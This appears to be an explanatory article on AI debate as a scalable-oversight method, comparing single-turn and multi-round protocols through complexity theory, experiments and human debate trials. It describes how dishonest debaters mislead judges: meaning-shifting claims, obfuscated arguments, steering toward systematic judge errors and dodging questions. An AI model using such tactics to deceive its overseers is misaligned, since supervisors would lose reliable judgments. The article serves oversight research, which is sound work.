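# Single-turn and multi-round debate: what rebuttal adds to a judge's accuracy

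## What is being compared: openings, rebuttals and rounds

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two advocates, usually copies of the same language model, argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who could not reliably settle the question alone picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers in scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that know or can do more than their supervisors, hope to use the verdicts to train models. A model would be rewarded for winning, so if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, it should learn to give true answers. The term "debate" is also used for discussions in which several models exchange drafts and then vote, but these have no judge and are a different subject.

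*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A refutation has to come after the lie, so the hypothesis seems to require debates in which the advocates can answer each other. But some experiments let each advocate speak only once. Each further speech uses more computation and takes more of the judge's attention, so the question is whether replies make the judge more accurate.

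### One question under several protocols

A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is a stage in which each side speaks once. A debater's first speech is its opening, and a rebuttal is a later speech that answers the other side. Some published papers use "turn" to mean a round. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) add a second round of counter-arguments to an earlier format with one argument per side, and call the result "two-turn" debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use "1-turn" for debates that consist of opening arguments only.

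Suppose Ada and Ben have both read a short story set at a polar weather station, and a judge who has not read it must decide why the engineer, Ilse, shuts off the heating. The correct answer is that she wants to force the crew to leave. Ada argues for this answer, and Ben argues that Ilse is saving fuel.

In a single-turn debate, Ada writes one statement and quotes a line in which Ilse packs the crew's bags the night before. Ben writes one statement and quotes Ilse telling the captain that the fuel will last nine days. Both quotations are genuine, and the judge has to choose between the statements without either advocate having seen the other's. A two-round debate adds a rebuttal from each. Ada can point out that Ilse had counted forty full drums an hour before she spoke to the captain, so she was lying about the nine days. Ben can reply that Ilse packed the bags for a routine inspection.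 In a third round, Ada may show that headquarters had cancelled the inspection, while Ben may claim that the drums held lamp oil, which the furnace cannot burn. The extra rounds give the judge more chances to learn that evidence is misleading, but also give Ben more chances to obscure what it shows.

A multi-round debate has at least one round of rebuttal after the openings. Kenton and colleagues use three rounds by default, as do Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

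In proposer-critic debate, Ada receives the question without a list of answers, works out her own and explains it, and the judge decides only whether her answer is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) labels the variants by who has spoken. In A, the judge sees only Ada's answer. In AB, Ben reads the answer and writes a critique; he quotes the nine days of fuel, and nobody mentions the forty drums. In ABA, Ada can mention them in a rebuttal. Because the judge rules on the final answer and not the reasoning behind it, Ben may find a real flaw in Ada's argument and still deserve to lose.

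| Protocol | What the judge reads | What nobody has answered |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn debate | An opening from each side | Both openings |
| Two-round debate | An opening and a rebuttal from each side | Both rebuttals |
| Three-round debate | An opening and two rebuttals from each side | Both final rebuttals |
| A | Ada's answer | The answer |
| AB | Ada's answer, Ben's critique | The critique |
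| ABA | Ada's answer, Ben's critique, Ada's rebuttal | Ada's rebuttal |

The rows for single-turn, two-round and three-round debate assume that both sides write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. In AB, Ben has already read what he attacks, so AB includes some of the engagement that two blind openings lack. Going from AB to ABA adds a chance for the answerer to defend the answer, which is a narrower change than going from one round to two. A result about one of these steps may therefore not apply to the other.

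### Speaking order and choice of sides

Khan and colleagues use simultaneous turns, in which both debaters see the transcript of earlier rounds and write at the same time. With sequential turns, the second debater also sees the first debater's speech from the current round. Kenton and colleagues observed in 2024 that the second debater can therefore rebut the first debater's final argument, while the first cannot rebut the second's. Sequential turns also make the term "single-turn" ambiguous, because the second debater can use their opening as a rebuttal and the first gets none. A single-turn debate excludes rebuttal only if the openings are simultaneous.

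In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters wrote their openings simultaneously and then took turns. The judge commented in every round and decided when to end the debate.

Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. With assigned sides, the experimenter gives one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, regardless of which answer each would have chosen. The debaters therefore always disagree, and one of them always argues for something false. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, one debater defends the answer that the same model gives when asked directly, and the opponent defends the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer. When it does, the later speeches have little to rebut, which affects any measurement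 of rebuttal in that format.

### Baselines: one advocate, or none

The usual one-sided baseline is consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer before the judge. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. They did this to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), in which the raters cannot tell true from false and the model learns only to sound truthful. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer. To keep the amount of argument equal, they doubled the consultant's length limit. Khan and colleagues likewise allowed a consultant 300 words per speech and each debater 150.

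The even split makes consultancy easy to beat, though. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy the advisor chooses which answer to defend, so a capable advisor will mostly defend correct ones.

Another variant very close to debate is double consultancy, a baseline from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge hears a consultant for each answer, and neither consultant responds to the other. If each consultant gives one speech, the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in a single-turn debate with simultaneous openings. Having an opponent can still affect how a model trains, but for the judge the two protocols can differ only if the debaters reply to each other.

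The judge may also decide alone. Khan and colleagues call a judge "naive" if it sees only the question and the possible answers, and "expert" if it can also read the source text. The naive judge's accuracy shows how much a person or model could guess, and the expert judge's accuracy gives a rough ceiling. When there is no hidden text, a judge deciding alone has to solve the problem itself. For proposer-critic debate, a closer comparison is protocol A, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no further advocacy.

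### Missing text and missing ability

Much of the evidence comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 reading-comprehension questions with four options each. The questions are about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), many of them science-fiction stories from the middle of the twentieth century. About half of the questions are labeled HARD, because most readers with only 45 seconds (40 to search the text and 5 to answer) chose wrongly while readers without a time limit chose correctly. People who had read the whole text reached 93.5% by majority vote over the full set and 89.1% on the HARD questions, so readers can find the answers. Debate experiments generally cut the four options to two, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

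The dataset suits debate because experimenters can withhold the story from the judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, and people who had not read the full text tried to choose between them. This arrangement is called information asymmetry, because the debaters can read a source that the judge sees only briefly or not at all. Later experiments added verified quotations, which the software marks as matching the story word for word, so debaters can choose their evidence but not invent it. The asymmetry was nearly complete in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges who had not yet heard any argument gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct in 91% of the debates.

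A judge can also see the whole problem but be less able than the debaters. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems and a smaller model as judge. Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. These judges have all the evidence but lack the skill to check a proof or find the input on which a program fails.

When the story is hidden from the judge, a second speech can reveal a line of text the judge would not otherwise have seen, whether or not it responds to the other debater. Michael and colleagues calculated that each round of their debates could reveal up to 1.8% of the story, and noted that debates of unlimited length could reveal all of it. When the judge already has the full problem, a rebuttal can only offer reasoning or direct the judge to a step worth checking. This second setting is probably closer to what people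 worry about with very capable systems, whose advantage would not consist only of having read documents that their supervisors have not.

### Scoring the verdicts

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It is a good measure when each debate sets one right answer against one wrong one and the experimenter balances the speaking order, because a judge who always picks the first speaker then scores 50%, no better than chance. Proposer-critic debate has no such balance. A good proposer is right most of the time, so a judge can score well by accepting every proposal.

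Take 100 proposed answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and three invented judges.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 by convention |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 72 | 2 | 74% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.51 |

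The judge who accepts everything has the same accuracy as the judge who checks, but gives no information about which answers are wrong and, if used in training, would reward every error.

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which is the average of separate F1 scores for right and wrong answers. For right answers, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN is the number of right answers the judge rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts. For wrong answers, TP is replaced by TN, the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The judge who checks scores 0.86 and 0.62, for a macro-F1 of 0.74.

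The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely the verdicts track the truth. It runs from −1 through 0, for verdicts unrelated to the truth, to 1 for perfect ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Kenton and colleagues chose MCC in their 2026 study because it draws on all four counts and is less affected than accuracy when right answers far outnumber wrong ones. MCC also stays at 0 in the table under random acceptance, whereas macro-F1 rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.49, although the verdicts contain no more information than before. A small difference in macro-F1 between two protocols may therefore reflect a change in how often the judge says yes. A rebuttal could plausibly cause such a change, especially in ABA, where the answerer speaks last.

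All of these measures describe the judge. Experiments that optimise the debaters often instead report proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, treats this as the final measure because training is meant to produce a model that answers correctly. Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can change independently.

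### Debate against no debate, and rebuttal against no rebuttal

Papers on debate often report that it beats consultancy, or that it fails to beat a judge working alone. Neither finding shows whether the rebuttals mattered. A three-round debate, unlike consultancy, has an opponent, and the opponent's opening may supply the whole benefit. In the story, Ben's quotation about the fuel already shows the judge that Ada's answer is open to dispute, before any rebuttal. Rebuttals might also improve on openings alone and still leave the judge less accurate than one who ignores the debaters and solves the problem.

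Elasky and colleagues' design separates the two questions. They run both debate and consultancy in a full version and an openings-only version, where the judge sees the proposed solution and, in debate, the critic's initial stance. Comparing full debate with full consultancy measures the value of having a critic, while comparing it with openings-only debate measures the value of the later speeches. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 by cutting their debates from three rounds to one. Michael and colleagues mainly compare debate with consultancy. Because their judges chose when to stop, their short and long debates may differ in difficulty as well as in the number of rebuttals.

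Even in a direct comparison, debates with several rounds differ from single-round debates in more than the chance to reply. The transcript is longer, a debater may introduce new quotations, and in sequential or proposer-critic formats a different side may have the last word. Researchers have to hold these factors constant before they can attribute a better verdict to the rebuttal itself.

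## Formal arguments that more rounds help a limited judge

In a 2018 theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues fixed the question, the judge and the skill of the debaters, and changed only the number of turns. Their argument is still the main formal reason to expect that replies help.

"AI Safety via Debate" introduces the idea with a dispute about where to go on holiday. The judge can compare two places but cannot think of every place in the world. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to Bali.

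If nobody can answer Bob's last point, Bali is the right verdict. A debate that stopped after two turns would have reached it by luck, since the judge had not thought about passports, and one that stopped after three would have reached the wrong verdict. A longer debate can therefore produce a worse verdict than a shorter one. Irving and colleagues want the debate to continue until one side expects no further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. They do not let the judge's confidence end it, because the judge may feel sure after the second turn and equally sure of the opposite after the third.

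They also limit what counts as a reply. If Alice answers "Bali" with "Hawaii", she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska. The debaters follow a single line of attack and defence through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. The judge can trust that line only because each side had the chance to switch to a line that favoured it more and could not find one.

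### From one statement to many turns

The formal version replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, describes which questions H can decide with the debaters' help.

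Working alone, the judge, H, can decide the problems in the class P. If Alice may make one statement, x, H only has to check it, which extends H's reach to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, such as a large sudoku. But one statement cannot easily show that no better answer exists. H may see that Alaska is pleasant without knowing whether some other place is better. If Bob may reply, he can name a better place whenever there is one, so Alice wins only by starting with the best. The question becomes whether there is (∃) a statement x such that, for every (∀) reply y, H sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀.

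| Turns | Question the debate settles | Complexity class | Closest experimental protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Judge alone |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | A |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | AB |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P | ABA |
| Grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Long debate |

The table omits blind, simultaneous openings because the formulas assume that each speaker has seen everything said before. The classes with a fixed number of turns form the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists believe that each extra turn lets the judge solve more problems, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both sides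 always make their best move.

A small formula shows why such a weak judge is enough. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and let Alice defend the claim

∃x ∀y ∃z (x = 1 and z ≠ y).

Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and Alice picks z, each 0 or 1, so there are eight possible games. If Alice picks 1, Bob picks 0, and Alice picks 1 again, the judge checks only that game (1 = 1, and 1 ≠ 0) and rules for Alice. The judge can ignore the other seven because Bob was free to choose the y that would hurt Alice most. With twenty alternating turns, there would be about a million possible games, and the judge would still check only one.

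Now suppose Alice cannot reply to Bob and has to state both x and z in her opening. Bob sets y equal to her z and wins, so the judge rejects a true claim that Alice could have defended with a rebuttal. If the formula had ended in "x = 1 and z = 1", Alice could have stated both values in her opening and still won. A rebuttal is necessary when the right response depends on which challenge the opponent makes and no single prepared statement can cover all the challenges.

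In a long debate, the debaters can also break a large claim into small ones. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to 26, so she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10 and challenges it. Alice splits that range again and claims 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. Bob challenges the 5, which should be 4. After at most seven halvings, Alice has to defend a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13 and rules for Bob. If Alice had said 25 and given the true count at every split, no challenge could have succeeded.

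The same halving works on a long chain of reasoning. Alice states the conclusion of the first half, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. A chain of a thousand steps needs about ten challenges. Irving and colleagues nevertheless call the complexity results analogies, because they do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

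### The debaters' work and the judge's reading

In the prime-counting debate, the judge has little to do, but the honest debater needs an enormous amount of computation. To count the primes among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate halves the range about 200 times, and the judge tests one number for primality. To give the right count, Alice would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any computer could perform. The theorem shows that the honest side wins if it already knows the answer, which is a strong condition when the question is difficult.

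*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this condition, but only for some of the problems in PSPACE. In its protocols, the honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. This is much closer to a contest between two copies of one model, neither of which has unlimited resources.

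Their protocols also cover processes that involve chance, which the 2018 method handled badly. Suppose Alice describes a simulation in which a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. Each toss is plausible by itself, so narrowing the dispute to one toss reveals no error, even though the whole sequence is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover instead of two debaters, and cites the classic theorem IP = PSPACE. Under that theorem, a judge who puts randomised questions to one untrusted prover over many rounds can also decide everything in PSPACE. The formal results therefore support interaction more clearly than they support adding a second debater. However, a human judge could hardly apply the theorem's algebraic checks to an ordinary argument, whereas an opponent can say what is wrong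 with it.

Longer debates might still demand more of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this demand with what they call debate query complexity: the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main technique is cross-examination. Take a yes-or-no question that a circuit of simple logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for it and her values for the two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes

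log₂(s) + 3 bits,

or about 23 bits for a million gates.

They then apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out each step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error, if there is one. This lets the judge decide any problem that debate can solve by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this at around 20 bits for a question of a million bits, whatever its difficulty. That figure ignores constant factors. If checking the debate took a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, their formula would give about 63 bits. This is still very little reading, but the debaters may have to produce an enormous transcript that goes mostly unread.

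The 2026 paper also gives a reason not to equate more turns with better oversight. In an alternative protocol, Alice and Bob take turns pointing to one input of the current gate, moving down through the circuit until they reach a bit of the original question. For a circuit a thousand layers deep with a million gates, this takes about a thousand short turns, and the judge reads all of them. Cross-examination settles the same question with one long speech by Alice and one short answer by Bob, and the judge reads only about 23 bits. It follows the AB format, and Alice needs no rebuttal because the judge can check the disputed gate directly.

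Real disputes often lack this last feature. In the story of the polar station, the judge cannot tell that Ben's quotation about the fuel is misleading until Ada mentions the forty drums. In formal terms, Ben's critique has not yet reached a claim that the judge can check. So the theory predicts that a rebuttal will help most when a critique leaves the judge with something to resolve, and will help little when the critique ends in a claim the judge can easily check.

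Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list as an open problem whether a judge could decide debates between actual language models by reading as few bits. Bits are also a poor measure of human attention, because a judge can compare three binary values without context but may need to read ten earlier sentences to understand one from the middle of an argument.

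### An experiment with pixels

The 2018 paper includes one measured experiment, which uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (those that form part of the written stroke). Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel to the judge until it had seen four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels.

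The debaters were search programs, not language models. Before each move they ran 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge, so they played close to optimally. For each image, Irving and colleagues ran one game for each of the nine wrong digits, and they counted the image as a win for the liar if any of these lies succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any mistake.

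| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gains are large, but they are weak evidence about rebuttal. Every pixel is a true piece of the image, so a later pixel can add evidence or change how the judge reads earlier ones, but it never corrects a false statement about them. Irving and colleagues also compare debate with random pixels, not with a version in which each side picks all its pixels without seeing the other's choices. Most of the improvement might come from two opposed sides choosing good evidence, whether or not they respond to each other.

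With four pixels, debate without commitment improves on random pixels by 11.5 percentage points, and commitment adds another 25.5. When the liar has to name one digit, the honest debater can choose pixels that count against that digit. But debaters in a single-turn debate also commit to their answers, so this benefit does not depend on later rounds. The step from four pixels to six does not isolate the effect of an extra round either, because it also changes the judge and the amount of evidence.

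The effect of turn order weakly suggests that responding helps. In the four-pixel game with commitment, the honest player won 86.7% of the time when moving second and 83.8% when moving first. Without commitment the gap was much wider, at 68.4% and 51.0%. But a liar who moves second gets the same advantage, so it is no reason to expect replies to favour the truth.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later replication, supports a cautious reading. It compares debate with consultancy, giving both the same budget for selecting pixels. It varies how hard the agents optimise by using quantilizers, which choose at random among the better moves instead of always taking the best. Against a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate barely beat a simple alternative with no debaters, which pooled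 the same judge's verdicts over many random sets of pixels. The paper concludes that debate helped mostly because the opponent limited the exploitation of the judge's mistakes, not because of the mechanism in the complexity argument. When the judges were trained on the pixels the agents chose, debate and consultancy performed about equally well.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people that is closer to rebuttal. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words before a judge who cannot see it, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn around the spot. Bob has to answer each such objection with a new explanation, until they disagree about a single pixel that Alice can reveal.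 In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game. They published no accuracy figures for it, and a revealed pixel is unusually firm evidence for the honest player to have.

### What the proofs assume

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play. In the small formula, Alice loses a true claim if she picks z equal to y. If an honest debater finds the necessary reply nine times out of ten and her opponent exploits every slip, she wins a debate that needs three such replies 73% of the time, and one that needs ten 35% of the time. Longer debates therefore require more reliable debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal debaters will also be honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle, with both debaters learning honesty and losing the skill of exposing lies because there are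 none left to expose, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

A debate can also run out of turns before it reaches anything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits that the question is too hard to settle in the time available and successfully defends that admission. Without this rule, the judge would still give a verdict, which may depend on who spoke last. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate has not converged.

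The proofs also assume that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worried that no reply would persuade a judge to reject a false statement they like. They also doubted whether people could follow a debate of a hundred statements if they could keep only three in mind at once. In theory, a judge with that limit is still strong enough, but a person may make more mistakes that way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

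Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime and makes no other mistake up to 100. This judge is right about 99% of the numbers, but Alice can still win every debate about this question. She claims that there are 26 primes and, at every split, places the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob makes the correct challenge each time, but the debate then arrives at 91, where the judge rules for Alice.

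Further rounds give a liar more claims to steer the debate towards. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each small claim in the liar's favour, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% across ten claims and 63% across a hundred. The liar still has to know the judge well enough to find a claim the judge will get wrong, but training against a judge is a good way to learn this.

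*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines this danger in recursive debates, which break a question into smaller ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise its finding that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. On this view, the judge's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the hardest claims a debater can steer the debate towards. A jury offers little protection if all its members share a false belief, such as that 91 is prime. Carro and colleagues found this pattern in panels of copies of one language model. When most copies held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and seven judges did no better than three.

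Some formal work cannot account for consistent errors in human judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle, a function that gives a fixed yes or no to every question put to it, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely, which is a sensible way to save human time. But if the oracle's answers are part of the definition of the problem, a protocol can be correct and still inherit every mistake that people consistently make.

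Finally, the opponent has to be able to say where the flaw is. Cross-examination works because a false calculation contains at least one false gate, but many arguments can be weak without containing a false statement. Ada's case about Ilse rests on the packed bags, the full drums and the cancelled inspection together, and Ben may accept all three but dispute how much they prove. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise how the evidence adds up and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure that this works when the parts do not combine by a simple rule. Even a logical argument can be so long and tangled that the honest side knows it is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a different protocol meant to solve this problem.

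## Reports from people who practised debate: when a rebuttal fails to expose an error

In late 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI tried debate with people in the roles the theory gives to ideal players. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes what went wrong. In each debate, an honest debater defended the correct answer to a physics problem and a dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. Most of the debaters were contractors or members of the team, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate.

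The team settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Judges could read the whole problem but lacked the understanding to solve it. The team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It set the accuracy target this high because honest debaters should win almost every time if honesty has the same systematic advantage in practice as in theory.

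At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The team suspected the workers of rushing, so it brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When an honest debater asked whether an answer would change if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and both sides often just slightly reworded their best point.

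A dishonest debater who set up the problem could break it down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this case than when they built their own. That could be a difficulty for formats such as AB, where an honest critic may have no answer of its own to argue for.

The team changed the rules after each kind of failure. Under the new rules, both debaters wrote a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, and then each objected to parts of the other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a second post from 2020, list the problems and the repairs, including these:

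| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater dodges questions | Each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| True claims add up to a misleading case | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater shifts the meaning of a claim | Cross-examination |
| A debater keeps the debate going in circles | Continuing costs part of the debater's score |
| A debater gains by overstating a probability | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |

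Both posts are case reports that give neither the number of debates nor the share of correct verdicts, and neither compares the debates with single-turn ones. The team also looked for questions on which debate ought to work but did not, so its failures are weak evidence of how often debate fails in general. The reports do show that capable people were able to beat an honest opponent who had every chance to reply, and they explain how.

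### A claim with two meanings

An example from the first post shows how a debater can escape a rebuttal. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. Suppose he supports this with two subclaims: there are three primes up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater attacks the first subclaim, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5. If she attacks the second, he says that "between" includes the endpoints and lists 5 and 7. He can defend each subclaim on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

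The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. More of the ice does end up under water, but water takes the place of the air that used to be there, so the total displacement stays the same. The argument has two steps, and each is sound under a different meaning:

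1. The displacement increases. This is true of the ice alone.
2. If the displacement increases, the water spills over. This is true of the ice and air together.

When the honest debater attacked the first step, the dishonest debater could say he meant the ice, and when she attacked the second, he could say he meant the whole object.

The honest debater could point out that her opponent had switched meanings, but she would have to explain, in very few characters, that he used one meaning to support the conclusion and another to defend the premise. The judge would then have to compare two speeches about an unfamiliar concept. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. The trick also depends on a rebuttal, because the dishonest debater chooses his meaning after seeing the attack. In a single-turn debate he could not adjust his meaning, but his opponent could not challenge the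 ambiguous argument either.

### Questions to an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that point, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about later attacks on the argument, so it cannot choose the meaning that suits the defence. The 2026 work on query complexity uses the same name for a different technique, in which one debater names a faulty gate.

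In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, she attacks the second step, because more ice under water does not imply total displacement has risen. If it says both, she attacks the first step. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. She may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. The judge reads only the quoted exchange.

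Because people can't be copied as language models can, Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for human debaters. The first is to go back to the earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent, fix that answer and replay the debate from there. The second is to use teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate helps to show whether a meaning has changed. Both are imperfect, and the first relies on good faith.

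Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures. In the formal model, cross-examination lets a judge decide a larger class of problems than PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater might still avoid saying anything specific enough to contradict. The team hoped that such a debater would also be unable to make a case, because his opponent could expose him by quoting his evasive answers as soon as he relied on the claim in question.

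### A flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows what is wrong with an argument but has trouble pinning it down, not one who doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. She found that the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to support an answer she was fairly sure was wrong. As the honest debater, she could not point to the faulty step.

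In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can find the error. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could also factor the number.

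They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false, and otherwise it is A itself. The debater then splits each of these in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, only one of them false.

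In the formal argument, the honest debater needed only about ten challenges to find the mistake in a thousand-step chain because she always knew which half contained it. Here she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The debate therefore nearly always ends at a true claim, and the judge rules for the liar. More rounds do not help because each requires another guess.

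A longer argument with scattered mistakes is just as hard to judge. Suppose that it has 1,000 steps, that each has an independent 0.3% chance of being wrong, and that the conclusion needs all of them. The chance that the argument contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But a judge who checks ten steps at random has only about a 3% chance of finding an error. The other 97% of the time, the argument looks the same as a sound one. For the judge to be 95% confident in an honest argument of the same length, the average chance of error per step would have to be about 0.005%. The judge therefore has to tell 99.995% certainty from 99.7% at any given step, which no ordinary reader can do.

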